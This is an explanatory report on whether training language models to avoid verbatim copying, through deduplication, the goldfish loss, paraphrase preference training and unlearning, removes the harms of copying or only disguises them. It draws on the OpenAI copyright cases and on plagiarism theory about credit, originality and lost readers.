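# Does Training a Language Model Not to Copy Word for Word Remove the Harm of Copying?

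## What it means to stop a model copying word for word

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting the next word. Developers train them on enormous collections of books, news articles and web pages, and a finished model can sometimes reproduce passages word for word. Authors and publishers object to this, and many have sued since 2023. Developers train and filter their models to make word-for-word repetition rare, but a model can still convey a passage's content in other words. Whether rewording removes what was wrong with the copying or only makes it harder to see is partly a question of copyright law and partly an older question about what writers owe the people whose work they draw on.

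### How a model comes to repeat its training text

A model begins as a very large set of random numbers, its parameters, which together turn a stretch of text into a prediction about the next word. Training adjusts them. OpenAI (2026), in a motion in the lawsuit that the Authors Guild and a group of well-known authors brought against it, illustrates the cycle with the fragment "drink red wine with". The model scores the words that might follow, perhaps 35% for "chicken" and 20% for "beef". The training program compares those scores with the word that did follow in the source text, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the right word would score higher next time. Then it moves on to another fragment, and so on millions of times. To write something new, the finished model runs the prediction in a loop: it picks a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. (Strictly, the units are tokens,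 which may be pieces of words.)

Most of what the parameters pick up this way is general, such as grammar, common facts and stock phrases. The model learns particular passages mainly through repetition. A sentence that occurs hundreds of times in the training text pushes the parameters in the same direction each time, until the model gives each next word in it a very high score. That is why a model can finish "four score and seven years ago". The procedure does not distinguish the Gettysburg Address, which anyone may copy, from a paragraph of a recent novel that hundreds of reviewers have quoted, as OpenAI acknowledges.

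A model's chance of reproducing a passage word for word rises steeply with the probability it gives each correct next word. If that probability is one half, which is already good guessing, the model has about a one in four billion chance of producing a particular run of 32 words. At 99% per word, the chance is about 72%.

Researchers say a model has memorized a training passage when it retains the passage well enough to produce it or give it unusually high probability. Getting the model to produce the passage is called extraction, and the lawyers in the OpenAI cases call the resulting text regurgitation. OpenAI says that the model stores no particular excerpt during training, which is true if storing means keeping a file on a disk. But in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Lemley, a law professor, and Cooper, a computer scientist, treat successful extraction as evidence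 that the model's weights (its parameters) encode the passage in some form.

### Four distances from a source

Four terms are usually enough to describe how closely a model's output follows a source. Verbatim copying repeats a run of words exactly. Near-verbatim copying changes, adds or drops only a few words. A close paraphrase uses different words but keeps the source's sequence of points, its detail and roughly its length. A summary is much shorter than the source and gives the main points in its own structure.

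Here is an invented sentence from an invented newspaper investigation, at each distance.

| Distance | Wording | Longest run of words shared with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The harbor board knew for eleven years that the east pier was rotting, and it twice paid a contractor to paint over the cracks rather than close the ferry landing in summer. | 32 |
| Near-verbatim | The harbor board knew for eleven years that the east pier was decaying, and it twice paid a contractor to paint over the cracks instead of closing the ferry landing in summer. | 12 |
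| Close paraphrase | For an eleven-year stretch port officials were aware of decay in the eastern jetty; on two occasions they hired a firm to hide the damage with paint, so that boats could keep docking through the tourist season. | 1 |
| Summary | To keep its ferries running, a port authority hid a failing pier. | 1 |

Changing four words cuts the longest shared run from 32 words to 12, so a search for, say, fifteen identical words in a row would miss the near-verbatim version. The bottom two rows matter more, because they show that counting matching words can't distinguish the close paraphrase from the summary. By the measure in the last column, both are equally far from the source. But the paraphrase gives the reader everything the reporter found out, in the same order, and is slightly longer than the original, while the summary leaves out the eleven years, the contractor and both coats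 of paint.

### Why developers suppress exact copies

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that a dozen similar cases were brought together in April 2025 before one federal judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein. According to Lemley and Cooper, more than a hundred suits over generative AI and copyright are pending. Most challenge training on copyrighted works, and a growing number challenge the models' output.

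OpenAI's main defense is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts applying it consider, among other things, how much of the work reaches the public and whether the copy can replace the original in the market. Reciting articles weakens the defense on both points, so evidence that a chatbot hardly ever does so helps OpenAI considerably. OpenAI uses this evidence to argue that, even if it copied whole articles for training, what matters is that it designed the models not to display them. Litigation cannot be the whole motive, because OpenAI says it was removing duplicate passages from its training data by 2019. It has since trained its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and added a filter on their output.

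### Twenty-four conversations in twenty million

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI filed a brief opposing the news publishers' request for judgment without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI says in the brief that its expert searched 20 million sampled ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated the publishers' text verbatim. *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI's own motion of September 4, gives the same figure with more detail.

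Twenty-four conversations in 20 million is 0.00012%, or about one in 833,000. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011% in their own analyses, so the experts are not far apart on the rate. The longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words, about as long as the pier sentence. A parallel search for the books in the Authors Guild case also counted near-verbatim text, and found 14 instances in the same 20 million conversations, the longest of which was 122 words.

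The publishers dispute the sample. In a July motion for sanctions, they allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and replaced about a tenth of the logs chosen for the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). As a result, they say, the sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched pages from the web. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. The motion was still pending when PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* described the September filings. Because of the dispute, the publishers have not yet asked for judgment against OpenAI on ChatGPT's output and are pressing that claim only against Microsoft for now.

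Even a perfect sample would leave the percentage hard to interpret, because nearly all of the conversations in the denominator are irrelevant. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers themselves had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims about output, which leaves fewer than 2,000 that did. Twenty-four in 2,000 is 1.2%, ten thousand times the headline rate. This is a poor estimate, because the concession was a round number in a legal argument, made before the publishers had the logs. But it shows how much the rate of copied news depends on whether we count all conversations or only the relevant ones.

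The number of conversations also matters. At OpenAI's rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim passages, and the publishers allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs. But if the sample is representative, few of those passages would be longer than a sentence or two.

None of this addresses reworded output. The Times's complaint, as OpenAI quotes it, is that ChatGPT regurgitates articles "verbatim" or "closely summariz[es]" them. The figure of 24 is a reply to the charge of verbatim copying, and it would not include an answer that told the pier story in the close paraphrase above. OpenAI answers the charge of close summary with a legal argument that nobody owns facts, so even if ChatGPT's browsing feature paraphrases or summarizes the facts in an article, "it would not matter". That may be a sound argument that reworded answers are permissible, but it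 gives no estimate of how common they are.

The count is also an imperfect measure of progress, because it would fall to zero whether training turned every would-be recitation into a close paraphrase or stopped the model from drawing on the articles altogether. The safeguard OpenAI describes for its browsing feature has the same problem. It limits how many words from any single source can appear in a response, but a close paraphrase can stay within that limit and still convey the article's content.

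The publishers' own brief of October 23 relies mostly on objections that do not depend on whether a model repeats an article's wording. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argue that training on articles and retrieving them to answer questions both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers. Judge Stein had not decided the fair use question by November 11, when Hendrix reported that the judge had just accepted 56 briefs from outside parties.

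### Two meanings of "fixed"

If the count did reach zero, someone might call the problem fixed. They might mean that the model's output no longer does the harm of copying or that the text is no longer in the model, and either can be true without the other.

An expert for the plaintiffs in the Authors Guild case sent OpenAI's models more than 5.3 million prompts, almost all of which supplied a passage from one of the books and told the model to continue it verbatim. The longest unbroken stretch he obtained was 1,899 words of George R. R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is 0.62% of the book and that it took brute force. That is a reasonable reply about ordinary use, but a model does not produce 1,899 consecutive words of a novel by luck, so the passage was in the weights whether or not ordinary users ever saw it. The models in the case run from GPT-3 to GPT-4o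 mini, all well behind OpenAI's current ones, so the result is weak evidence of how much a new model retains. It does show that a model can hold long memorized passages even if it very rarely reproduces them in everyday conversations.

What stays in the weights matters legally because a copy can infringe even if no one reads it. Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model contains a copy of a novel, creating the model is itself an act of copying, and so is downloading it to a company server, even if the novel never appears in an output. Fair use might still excuse either act. A German court has found such copies in ChatGPT, an English court found none in an image generator, and American courts have not yet addressed the question. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of the earlier cases, and Cooper expect American judges to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They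 call that result unsatisfying as policy. Oddly, a model might no longer legally contain a copy once its developer made the work hard to extract.

Even if the text were removed from the model, a chatbot with web access could fetch the article and reword it.

So the question is mainly about output, and whether a close paraphrase still does what made copying the exact words objectionable, such as denying credit, presenting borrowed work as original or drawing readers away from the source. If it does, the harm is also harder to find. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert reviewed all 68 passages that the two sides' experts had flagged in 108 million conversations, and judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. A reader who has doubts about an exact sentence can paste it into a search engine, but the close paraphrase of the pier story has no phrase to match.

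The report next covers what was wrong with copying, because we have to identify the harm before we can test for it. After that, it covers methods of suppressing copying and ways to measure copying that shares no run of words with its source. It then tests close paraphrase for originality, copyright infringement, credit to the source and lost readers. The choice of remedy depends on which of these tests the paraphrase fails.

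## What is wrong with copying: credit, originality and lost readers

A close paraphrase can be as objectionable as an exact copy only if the objection to copying is not about the repeated words. Most accounts of what is wrong with copying are instead about the credit the source should have had, the work the copier claims to have done, or the readers the copy takes away.

People often use "plagiarism" and "copyright infringement" as synonyms, which blurs these complaints together. Frye (2016), in *Plagiarism is Not a Crime*, separates the two by what they require: copyright requires permission, and norms against plagiarism require credit. A pirate who reprints a novel under the novelist's own name infringes copyright without plagiarizing. A professor who published Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1897 essay *The Path of the Law* as the professor's own would commit a grave academic offense and infringe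 nothing, because the copyright has expired. (Frye takes the Holmes example from David Nimmer, another legal scholar.)

Lemley and Ouellette (2025), in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, add another kind of harm: bad scholarly practice, such as not checking one's claims. They warn regulators against assuming that the three kinds of harm increase and decrease together. They sort harms by the rule broken, but sorting them by who loses something is more useful for judging whether rewording helps.

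### Credit

The concern about attribution is that a writer may use someone's work without saying whose it is. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give an invented example in *The Provenance Problem*. A scholar asks ChatGPT for help with an essay and receives a good paragraph that follows the ideas of an obscure 1975 paper by Smith. The scholar has never heard of Smith, and the chatbot does not mention her, so the scholar publishes the paragraph and gets the credit for Smith's ideas. Academic hiring, promotion and funding depend on such credit.

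The scholar could disclose all use of AI, including the prompts. Earp and colleagues point out that the scholar would then no longer take unearned credit, but Smith would still go unmentioned. Lemley and Ouellette likewise conclude that a note saying AI helped does not credit the people whose ideas the AI used.

Leaving out a source also harms readers, whether or not anyone owns the facts. Suppose that a later paper found an error in Smith's argument and another paper repaired it. A reader who doesn't know the argument is Smith's may miss both papers, and repeat the error or spend a month rediscovering the repair. The harm is more serious in the invented pier story from the previous section, where the reader reads that port officials paid to hide dangerous damage but can't tell whether the allegation rests on documents or on dockside gossip.

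Smith has a complaint only if her paper influenced the paragraph. A model might have produced the same idea by chance, even if she had never written about it. Earp and colleagues think influence is more likely for a well-known paper in a small field, and they allow that Smith's own case may be a coincidence. Influence is much easier to establish when a chatbot has fetched an article from the web and reworded it, and in that case the chatbot could have named its source.

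### Originality

The originality concern is that the copier falsely claims to have done the work, which mainly affects people other than the source. Posner, then a federal judge, argued in *The Truth about Plagiarism* (2003) that a plagiarist's real victims are honest competitors, who build their reputations without plagiarizing. He considered plagiarism by students and professors the most serious kind because it corrupts the system for evaluating them.

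His later book, *The Little Book of Plagiarism* (2007), turns this into a definition, which Frye quotes. Plagiarism is unauthorized copying that the copier claims as original, where the claim leads the audience to behave differently than it would if it knew the truth. For example, a teacher gives a higher grade, or a customer buys the wrong book. In a 1992 law review article that Frye also quotes, Laurie Stearns observed that plagiarists may well produce better work than they could have alone, but that people despise them anyway because they cheat to get a benefit they haven't earned.

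Copyists often take unearned credit for labor rather than genius. A Slate essay on Posner's book discusses the novelist Ian McEwan, whose *Atonement* has a few passages closely resembling Lucilla Andrews's wartime memoir. McEwan acknowledged Andrews in the book, and a few hundred words hardly affect anyone's view of his originality. According to the essay, rewording the passages would still have mattered because it would have taken effort, and it seems unfair that Andrews worked out how to describe cleaning a soldier's wounds while McEwan more or less copied her description. That is a plausible account of how people feel about copying. But if the effort of rewording is what makes amends, rewording by a machine doesn't make amends, because it takes no effort.

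Critics of AI text also complain that it adds nothing new. This is a shortcoming, but it wrongs nobody unless the writer implies that the text does add something new. Posner calls it absurd to criticize textbook authors for borrowing other historians' ideas without notes, because textbooks aren't presented as original and are often more reliable for containing only accepted ideas.

Academic rules have long rejected rewording as an excuse for copying. The Modern Language Association's definition of plagiarism, as Frye quotes it, includes "paraphrasing someone else's argument as your own", and the University of Kentucky's policy covers borrowed ideas and organization as well as wording. Frye quotes both to show how vague they are, and he has a point that their limits are unclear. But both fairly clearly cover a close paraphrase handed in without a source.

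### Lost readers

Market substitution harms whoever depends on income from the source's sales, subscriptions or advertising. In another example from Posner's book, a customer buys a book without knowing that it contains large chunks of another writer's book, which the customer would otherwise have bought. That lost sale depends on deception, but sales can also be lost without it. If a website paraphrases a paywalled article in full and names the newspaper at the top, the reader is not misled and may be delighted, but the newspaper has still lost a possible subscriber. Prominent credit does not make up for that loss unless people follow it back to the article.

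But a source can lose readers without being wronged. If a rival paper sends its own reporter to the harbor and gets a better story, it will also take readers from the first, and most people would call that competition. The complaint has to be that the copier competes by using the source's investment without sharing the cost. Even that complaint is not decisive, because, as Lemley and Ouellette say, intellectual property law does not aim to punish every free ride. Martin (2026), in *Automated plagiarism*, notes that AI summaries in search results have sharply reduced clicks through to the sites they draw on. How often readers stay away because of a paraphrase is an empirical question.

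### Whether a model can plagiarize

Some of these complaints seem to need a culprit, and it is unclear whether a language model can be one. Martin gives the argument that a model has no purposes and intends no deception, so perhaps only its user can plagiarize, and the counterargument that its output can do just what a human plagiarist's does. Martin finds it useful to say that a student who hands in such text plagiarizes from a plagiarist, much like a politician who reads out a speech that the speechwriter stole. The comparison describes well how the text is passed along, but it doesn't establish that the model can be blamed. *The question of AI authorship* (2026) reports a consensus in publishing against crediting models as authors, and it would be odd to blame a model for falsely claiming a status that publishing doesn't grant it.

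Earp and colleagues say that a model is not a moral agent. A senior colleague who passes on Smith's idea after forgetting where it came from can take some of the blame. When a chatbot does it, nobody takes that share of the blame, and they describe the result as a crime with a victim and no perpetrator.

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) also places the fault in the process. He calls it "automated plagiarism" when models restate scientific work without credit, whatever the researcher using them intends. He adds that the false claim of discovery often comes from the user, who asks the model whether a result is new and is told that a search did not find it. However, his evidence that models reproduce their training text covers only verbatim passages. He says he expects them to reproduce ideas often as well.

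Smith loses credit and a newspaper loses a subscriber whether or not anyone is to blame, so these harms don't depend on whether a model can be guilty. Only the originality concern needs someone to claim the work, and that is normally the person who puts their name on the model's text.

### Six cases

The three concerns often occur together, so they look like one concern. The table separates them. Three of its cases use the paywalled investigation behind the pier story.

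| Case | Long run of shared words? | Attribution | Originality | Market substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor publishes *The Path of the Law* as the professor's own | Yes | Fails: readers don't learn that Holmes wrote it | Fails: the professor claims Holmes's work | Little or no harm: anyone may reprint the essay |
| A website closely paraphrases the pier investigation, naming and linking to the newspaper | No | Passes | Passes: it adds nothing, but doesn't pretend to | Fails: many readers won't need the article |
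| A news story uses one fact from the investigation without saying who found it | No | Fails by academic norms; journalists often let it pass | Passes: nobody takes the reporter to be claiming the discovery | Passes: one fact seldom replaces an article |
| A student hands in an essay bought from a willing writer | None with any published text | Mostly passes: the writer sold the credit | Fails: the teacher grades someone else's work | Passes |
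| A critic quotes two sentences of a novel in a review, with credit | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A blogger has a chatbot closely paraphrase the pier investigation and posts the result as the blogger's own reporting | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Martin would dispute the one on the bought essay's attribution, since he holds that ghostwriting is plagiarism even when the ghostwriter is paid. But each concern can arise largely or entirely without the others: attribution with the single fact, originality with the bought essay, and market substitution with the credited paraphrase. A developer who fixes one has no reason to expect the others to disappear. For instance, adding links to a chatbot's answers would help the newspaper's reputation but might not help its revenue.

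A test for copying that only matches words would flag the critic, who repeats a long run of words but does nothing wrong. It would miss the blogger, who repeats no long run but gives no credit, adds nothing original and draws readers away from the source.

### What matching words are evidence of

Matching words are evidence that one text came from another. Two reporters who investigate the same pier independently will not both write the same 32-word sentence. Frye also notes that copying is the one thing infringement and plagiarism have in common, so a long match is a sensible place to start an inquiry. But the matching words alone can't establish whether the copier gave credit, claimed the work or took readers from the original.

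Finding no match is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how people copy. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of people who copy an article leave at least one long run of its words intact, and that people who write independently never reproduce one. If a text initially seems equally likely to be copied or independent, finding no long run should lower the probability of copying from 50% to about 17%. But if copiers use a tool that breaks up the long runs in 99% of copies, finding none lowers the probability only to 49.7%, so the check is of little use.

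The first figure is meant to resemble people working by hand. Thorough rewording used to take time and some grasp of the subject, so many copyists didn't bother, and a text that matched no other was more likely to be the writer's own. Fishman argues in *The Copy Process* that the effects of copying often depend on how the copy is made. Copying can be slow or quick, and it may or may not teach the copier anything. A chatbot can reword an article in seconds, and its user doesn't need to understand the article.

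Training and filtering a model against long matches moves it toward the second figure, even if the developer has good motives. A match in the model's output would still be about as good evidence of copying as before, but finding no match would be only very weak evidence that the model hadn't copied.

### The case for free reuse

There is a serious argument that none of this matters, because changing the words does remove the wrong. OpenAI says that nobody owns facts, and this argument extends the point to ideas. Copyright law protects neither facts nor ideas. Posner remarks that another phrase for copying an idea is "dissemination of ideas". If writers needed a license for every idea, or risked disgrace for not crediting some forgotten originator, ideas would spread more slowly. He would reserve the word "plagiarism" for literal copying that deceives, and treat most failures to give credit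 as minor. By that standard, a model that never copied literally could not plagiarize.

Journalism already works largely this way. Columbia Journalism Review's *Steal This Idea* calls nearly all of it "second-order", meaning that journalists report and interpret what other people think and do. A close paraphrase of the pier investigation would bring the news to people who take the ferry and can't afford the newspaper.

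Frye goes further in *Plagiarize This Paper* (2020), where he says that academics use plagiarism norms to own ideas because copyright won't let them. Consistent with this view, he has offered to put other people's names on his own articles, according to Techdirt's *Plagiarism Is Fine*. His fullest argument, in the 2016 article, disputes Posner's claim that plagiarism defrauds readers. Frye replies that readers assume uncredited work is original only because a norm requires it to be, so the reliance that the norm creates can't justify it. He also sees no evidence that scholars would stop writing without a right to credit. Authors outside universities keep producing facts and ideas even though they know anyone is free to use them.

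In *Aspirational Attribution* (2026), a response to Lemley and Ouellette, he applies this to AI. He thinks credit should be voluntary, and that making it compulsory restricts the use of shared ideas to the benefit of people who are already well known. He suggests we should assume that an idea produced by a model is conventional wisdom and belongs to nobody. Making the user search for its origin would be pointless, because any reader could run the same search.

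For single facts and widely held ideas, this seems right. Nobody should have to trace the remark that salt water rots wood. The argument is much weaker for a close paraphrase of one source, partly for a reason Frye accepts. He grants that credit often helps readers by backing up factual claims and pointing to further reading, and that authors should feel obliged to give it where it does. Credit would clearly help readers assess an allegation about a particular port authority. If only one newspaper has reported the allegation, it also isn't conventional wisdom, so a search for its origin would have a definite answer.

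The charge of circularity is weaker than it appears. Drivers keep to the right only because a rule tells them to, and they would be just as safe if everyone kept to the left, but a driver on the wrong side still endangers others. Similarly, a community could openly agree to stop expecting originality, but until it does, a writer who secretly ignores the expectation misleads people. Some readers also rely on originality for reasons that don't depend on the norm. A teacher reads an essay to find out what the student can do, and would want to know that even without a rule against plagiarism.

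It is still unclear who would pay for discovering the facts. Frye observes that people keep discovering them without any right to credit, but he was writing in 2016, when restating a long investigation took a person an hour or two. *The Copy Process* argues that, in general, innovators face less risk from competitors when imitation is expensive. Imitation is now nearly free, which may or may not reduce the supply of new reporting, and an argument for copying based on the spread of knowledge depends on that supply continuing. A short summary with a link would also spread the main finding, and it would leave readers a reason to visit the newspaper.

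### When rewording only disguises copying

Rewording can undo a wrong if the words were what the copier took. A reviewer of Frye's work on the site Jotwell describes plagiarists as fooling readers about who came up with "a penetrating idea or a felicitous sentence". Restating the sentence in flat prose removes most of what was taken, but restating the idea does not. Close paraphrase therefore loses much of a poem but very little of the pier investigation, because the reporter contributed the facts about the eleven years, the contractor and the two coats of paint.

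This suggests testing a reworded text by imagining it with the source's own words put back and everything else unchanged, including the credit, the place of publication and the audience, then asking what would be wrong with that version. Surface rewording merely disguises copying when the writer or model made the text from that source and an objection to the restored version applies about as strongly to the reworded one. A rival reporter who found the same facts independently doesn't meet the first condition, and a critic who rewords a quotation that was unobjectionable to begin with doesn't meet the second.

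The blogger's post meets both conditions for all three concerns. It denies the reporter credit, presents work the blogger didn't do as the blogger's own, and gives readers the story without a subscription. It would do the same if it used the newspaper's sentences instead of the chatbot's. The only difference is that a search for matching text would have caught the newspaper's sentences.

The answer can also differ by concern. If the blogger had posted only the one-sentence summary of the pier story, again without credit, readers still wouldn't know whose finding it was. But anyone who wanted to know how long the port authority had known, or whom it had paid, would have to read the newspaper.

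## What the methods suppress and what stays in the model

Developers can try to prevent copying before, during or after training, or while the model is writing. At nearly every stage, they target the source's exact words, so they mostly miss close paraphrases. One method even trains the model to write such paraphrases.

### Removing duplicates before training

Models memorize passages mainly because they are repeated in the training data, so developers delete the duplicates. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplication software, cites a 2022 experiment in which removing exact duplicates cut verbatim memorization about tenfold. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports a smaller reduction. Among sequences that originally appeared fewer than 35 times, a model trained on deduplicated data memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% without deduplication. Deduplication made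 no difference for sequences with more than about 100 copies, probably because the software missed many near-identical copies.

Training on near-copies of a text is almost as easy to detect as training on exact copies. For *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten copies of made-up sequences in a model's training data and measured how reliably a test could tell that the model had trained on them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.90 with exact copies and 0.87 when the researchers replaced four tokens in the copies.

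Deduplication does not penalize anything the model writes, and it leaves in place every article that retells a source in other words. If forty newspapers rewrote the pier investigation, all forty versions would probably stay in the training data. Training would then repeat the eleven years and the contractor in forty wordings, which would help the model learn those facts without memorizing any one version's sentences.

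### The goldfish loss

Ordinary training scores the model on every token of a passage. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the score:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) · Σᵢ Gᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, P is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives it after the tokens before it, and Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if training skips it. |G| is the number of tokens that count. A skipped token still serves as context for later ones, but training never teaches the model to predict it. When the model later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original.

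Training skips about one token in k, with k often set to 4. To choose which tokens to skip, Hans and colleagues run the preceding 13 tokens through a hash, a fixed scrambling function, and skip the next token if the result falls in the lowest 1/k of the hash's range. The same 13 tokens always give the same result, so a passage that appears on many web pages has the same gaps on each. If the choice were random each time, the gaps would differ between copies and the model would eventually fill them all in.

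Small drops in per-token accuracy compound over a long passage. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99.9% will recite 256 tokens in a row about 77% of the time. If training skips a third of those tokens, and the model predicts the skipped ones correctly 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%.

To test the goldfish loss under harsh conditions, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles verbatim with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss.

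But most of each article still counted toward the training score, and in an appendix Hans and colleagues checked how much of the meaning survived. They used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using another language model. Continuations from the ordinary model scored 97% against the originals, those from the goldfish model 75%, and those from a model that had never seen the articles 5%. Hans and colleagues conclude that goldfish models produce paraphrases of their training data. The result is suggestive, but BERTScore also rises when two texts merely share words or a topic. In the one sample they print, the goldfish model continues the opening of *Harry Potter* with remarks about the Dursleys not being witches or wizards, which fit the story but don't restate the book's next sentences.

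The goldfish loss stops recitation in larger models. Later tests mostly use ROUGE-L, roughly the share of a passage's words that the output repeats in the same order, with gaps allowed. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model that had seen each passage 128 times scored above 0.95 on most of them after ordinary training and below 0.4 with the goldfish loss. *Apertus* (2025) reports about 0.18 for two Swiss models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, no higher than for unrelated texts. *Democratizing AI* (2025) found similar results in models of up to 405 billion parameters, with a small rise in the largest, which had probably memorized some of the text before the experiment began. All three papers measured matching words, so they don't show how much the models still paraphrase the passages.

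### Training a model to prefer the paraphrase

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, took finished models and trained them to prefer a paraphrase to the text they had memorized. (The name stands for Paraphrase Preference Optimization.)

They began by finding out what each model could recite. They took a million web documents, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and had it write the next 32. They kept the 16,000 passages, each 96 tokens long, where the continuation came closest to the original. Then they had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrite each passage with the same meaning in different words. Each training pair consists of an original, x, and its paraphrase, y, and the loss for the pair is

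−log σ( β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β · log[π(x)/π₀(x)] )

Here π is the probability the model now gives a text, and π₀ is the probability it gave that text before this round of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the paraphrase becomes more likely and the original less likely, relative to their starting probabilities. At the start, both ratios of π to π₀ are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. With β at 0.1, making the paraphrase a thousand times more likely and the original a thousand times less likely would lower the loss to about 0.22.

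If the pier sentence were in the training set, x would be the newspaper's sentence and y would be something like the close paraphrase in the first section's table. So a close paraphrase is the right answer here, not just an output that avoids the penalty. The loss also doesn't depend on whether either text names the newspaper.

The results, in percent:

| Model | Web passages recited | Book passages recited | 11-word runs also found in web text | Famous openings quoted on request |
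|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B, told not to copy | 16.0 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B after ParaPO with a switch, copying off | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| The same model, copying on | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

A passage counts as recited if the continuation scores above 0.5 on ROUGE-L. The openings come from books and poems in the public domain. For the 11-word runs, Chen and colleagues compared stories, poems and speeches that the models wrote with a large training collection. Tulu 3 8B is Llama 3.1 8B with further training to follow instructions, and that training had already removed much of the recitation.

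Most of the drop in recitation seems to come from training the model against the memorized original. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama on the paraphrases alone, it still recited 11.8% of the book passages. When they built the pairs from random passages instead of memorized ones, it recited 12.6%. The rate fell to 1.6% only when the pairs included a memorized original.

The plain version of ParaPO also nearly destroyed Llama's ability to quote. That is a loss, because a reader who asks for the opening of a public-domain poem wants the exact words and wrongs nobody by getting them. To restore quotation, Chen and colleagues built a version in which the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, includes a line allowing or forbidding copying. They reversed the preference in roughly half of the pairs so that the model learned to favor the original text when copying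 was allowed.

The last two rows of the table describe the same weights, and changing one line of the prompt raises quotation from 10.5% to 27.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model still has the text memorized and learns when not to reproduce it. Instructions have less effect on a model without this training. Telling the original Tulu not to copy lowered web recitation only from 19.9% to 16.0%.

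It is less clear what the models write instead of the recited text. ParaPO reduced long matching runs but barely reduced short ones. In Llama's stories, for example, the share of five-word runs found elsewhere fell from 99.0% to 98.4%. Chen and colleagues speculate that the model stops reciting once it has written a long stretch of memorized text. It could then paraphrase what comes next or write something new, and either would lower the scores. They didn't measure which happens, and they acknowledge that ParaPO does not target events, characters or style that a model reproduces in other words. The training pairs suggest that the model paraphrases, but this still needs to be checked.

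### Unlearning and editing

Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain texts, called the forget set. It works well on those texts but poorly on others. When Chen and colleagues applied two unlearning methods to Llama with a collection of books as the forget set, its recitation of book passages fell from 15.6% to 0.4% or less, but it still recited about 28% of the web passages.

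Whether a paraphrase escapes detection depends on the test. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) describes two standard scores. One measures how many words match the original when the model continues a passage it was trained to forget. A model that closely paraphrased the passage would pass. The other compares the model's answers to factual questions about the text with the correct answers. A model that could still paraphrase the pier investigation would probably fail this test, because it could answer a question about the eleven years. Unlearning is therefore one of the few approaches whose usual tests can penalize a model for retaining the facts in a paraphrase, at least when the questions cover those facts.

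A model that scores well on an unlearning test may still be able to use the information it was meant to forget. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested whether models that had unlearned well-known people could still connect facts about them. With less famous people, the models never produced the forbidden name but were still right 60% to 90% of the time. With the most famous, they reconstructed the name in their reasoning and used it to get from one fact to another. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) finds traces of supposedly unlearned information in the hidden states, the intermediate numbers a model computes before producing its next word. It proposes training the model against a probe designed to read the information from those states.

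Fiction raises the same problem, with style and plot instead of facts. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) trained small Llama models on translated historical Dutch literature, applied unlearning, and had another model judge how closely the output followed the originals in voice, character, plot and setting. Unlearning reduced the similarity substantially but left some of the style behind. The models' output already resembled the books somewhat before training, which weakens the evidence that the remaining style comes from memory.

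Editing is narrower than unlearning. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) take a passage that a model is known to recite, find a few neurons that help produce it, and change what those neurons contribute so that selected words of the passage become less likely. After at most five such changes per passage, 24.45% of 634 passages were still recoverable, compared with 32.02% for the best earlier method of this kind. They say they don't claim to remove the underlying information.

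Their measure of success would also count some near-verbatim copies as suppressed, and would certainly count a close paraphrase that way. A 20-token passage counts as recovered if any of 21 attempts scores at least 0.75 on BLEU, which counts matching runs of up to four tokens. In the usual version of BLEU, changing two well-separated tokens out of twenty lowers the score to about 0.71, which is below the threshold.

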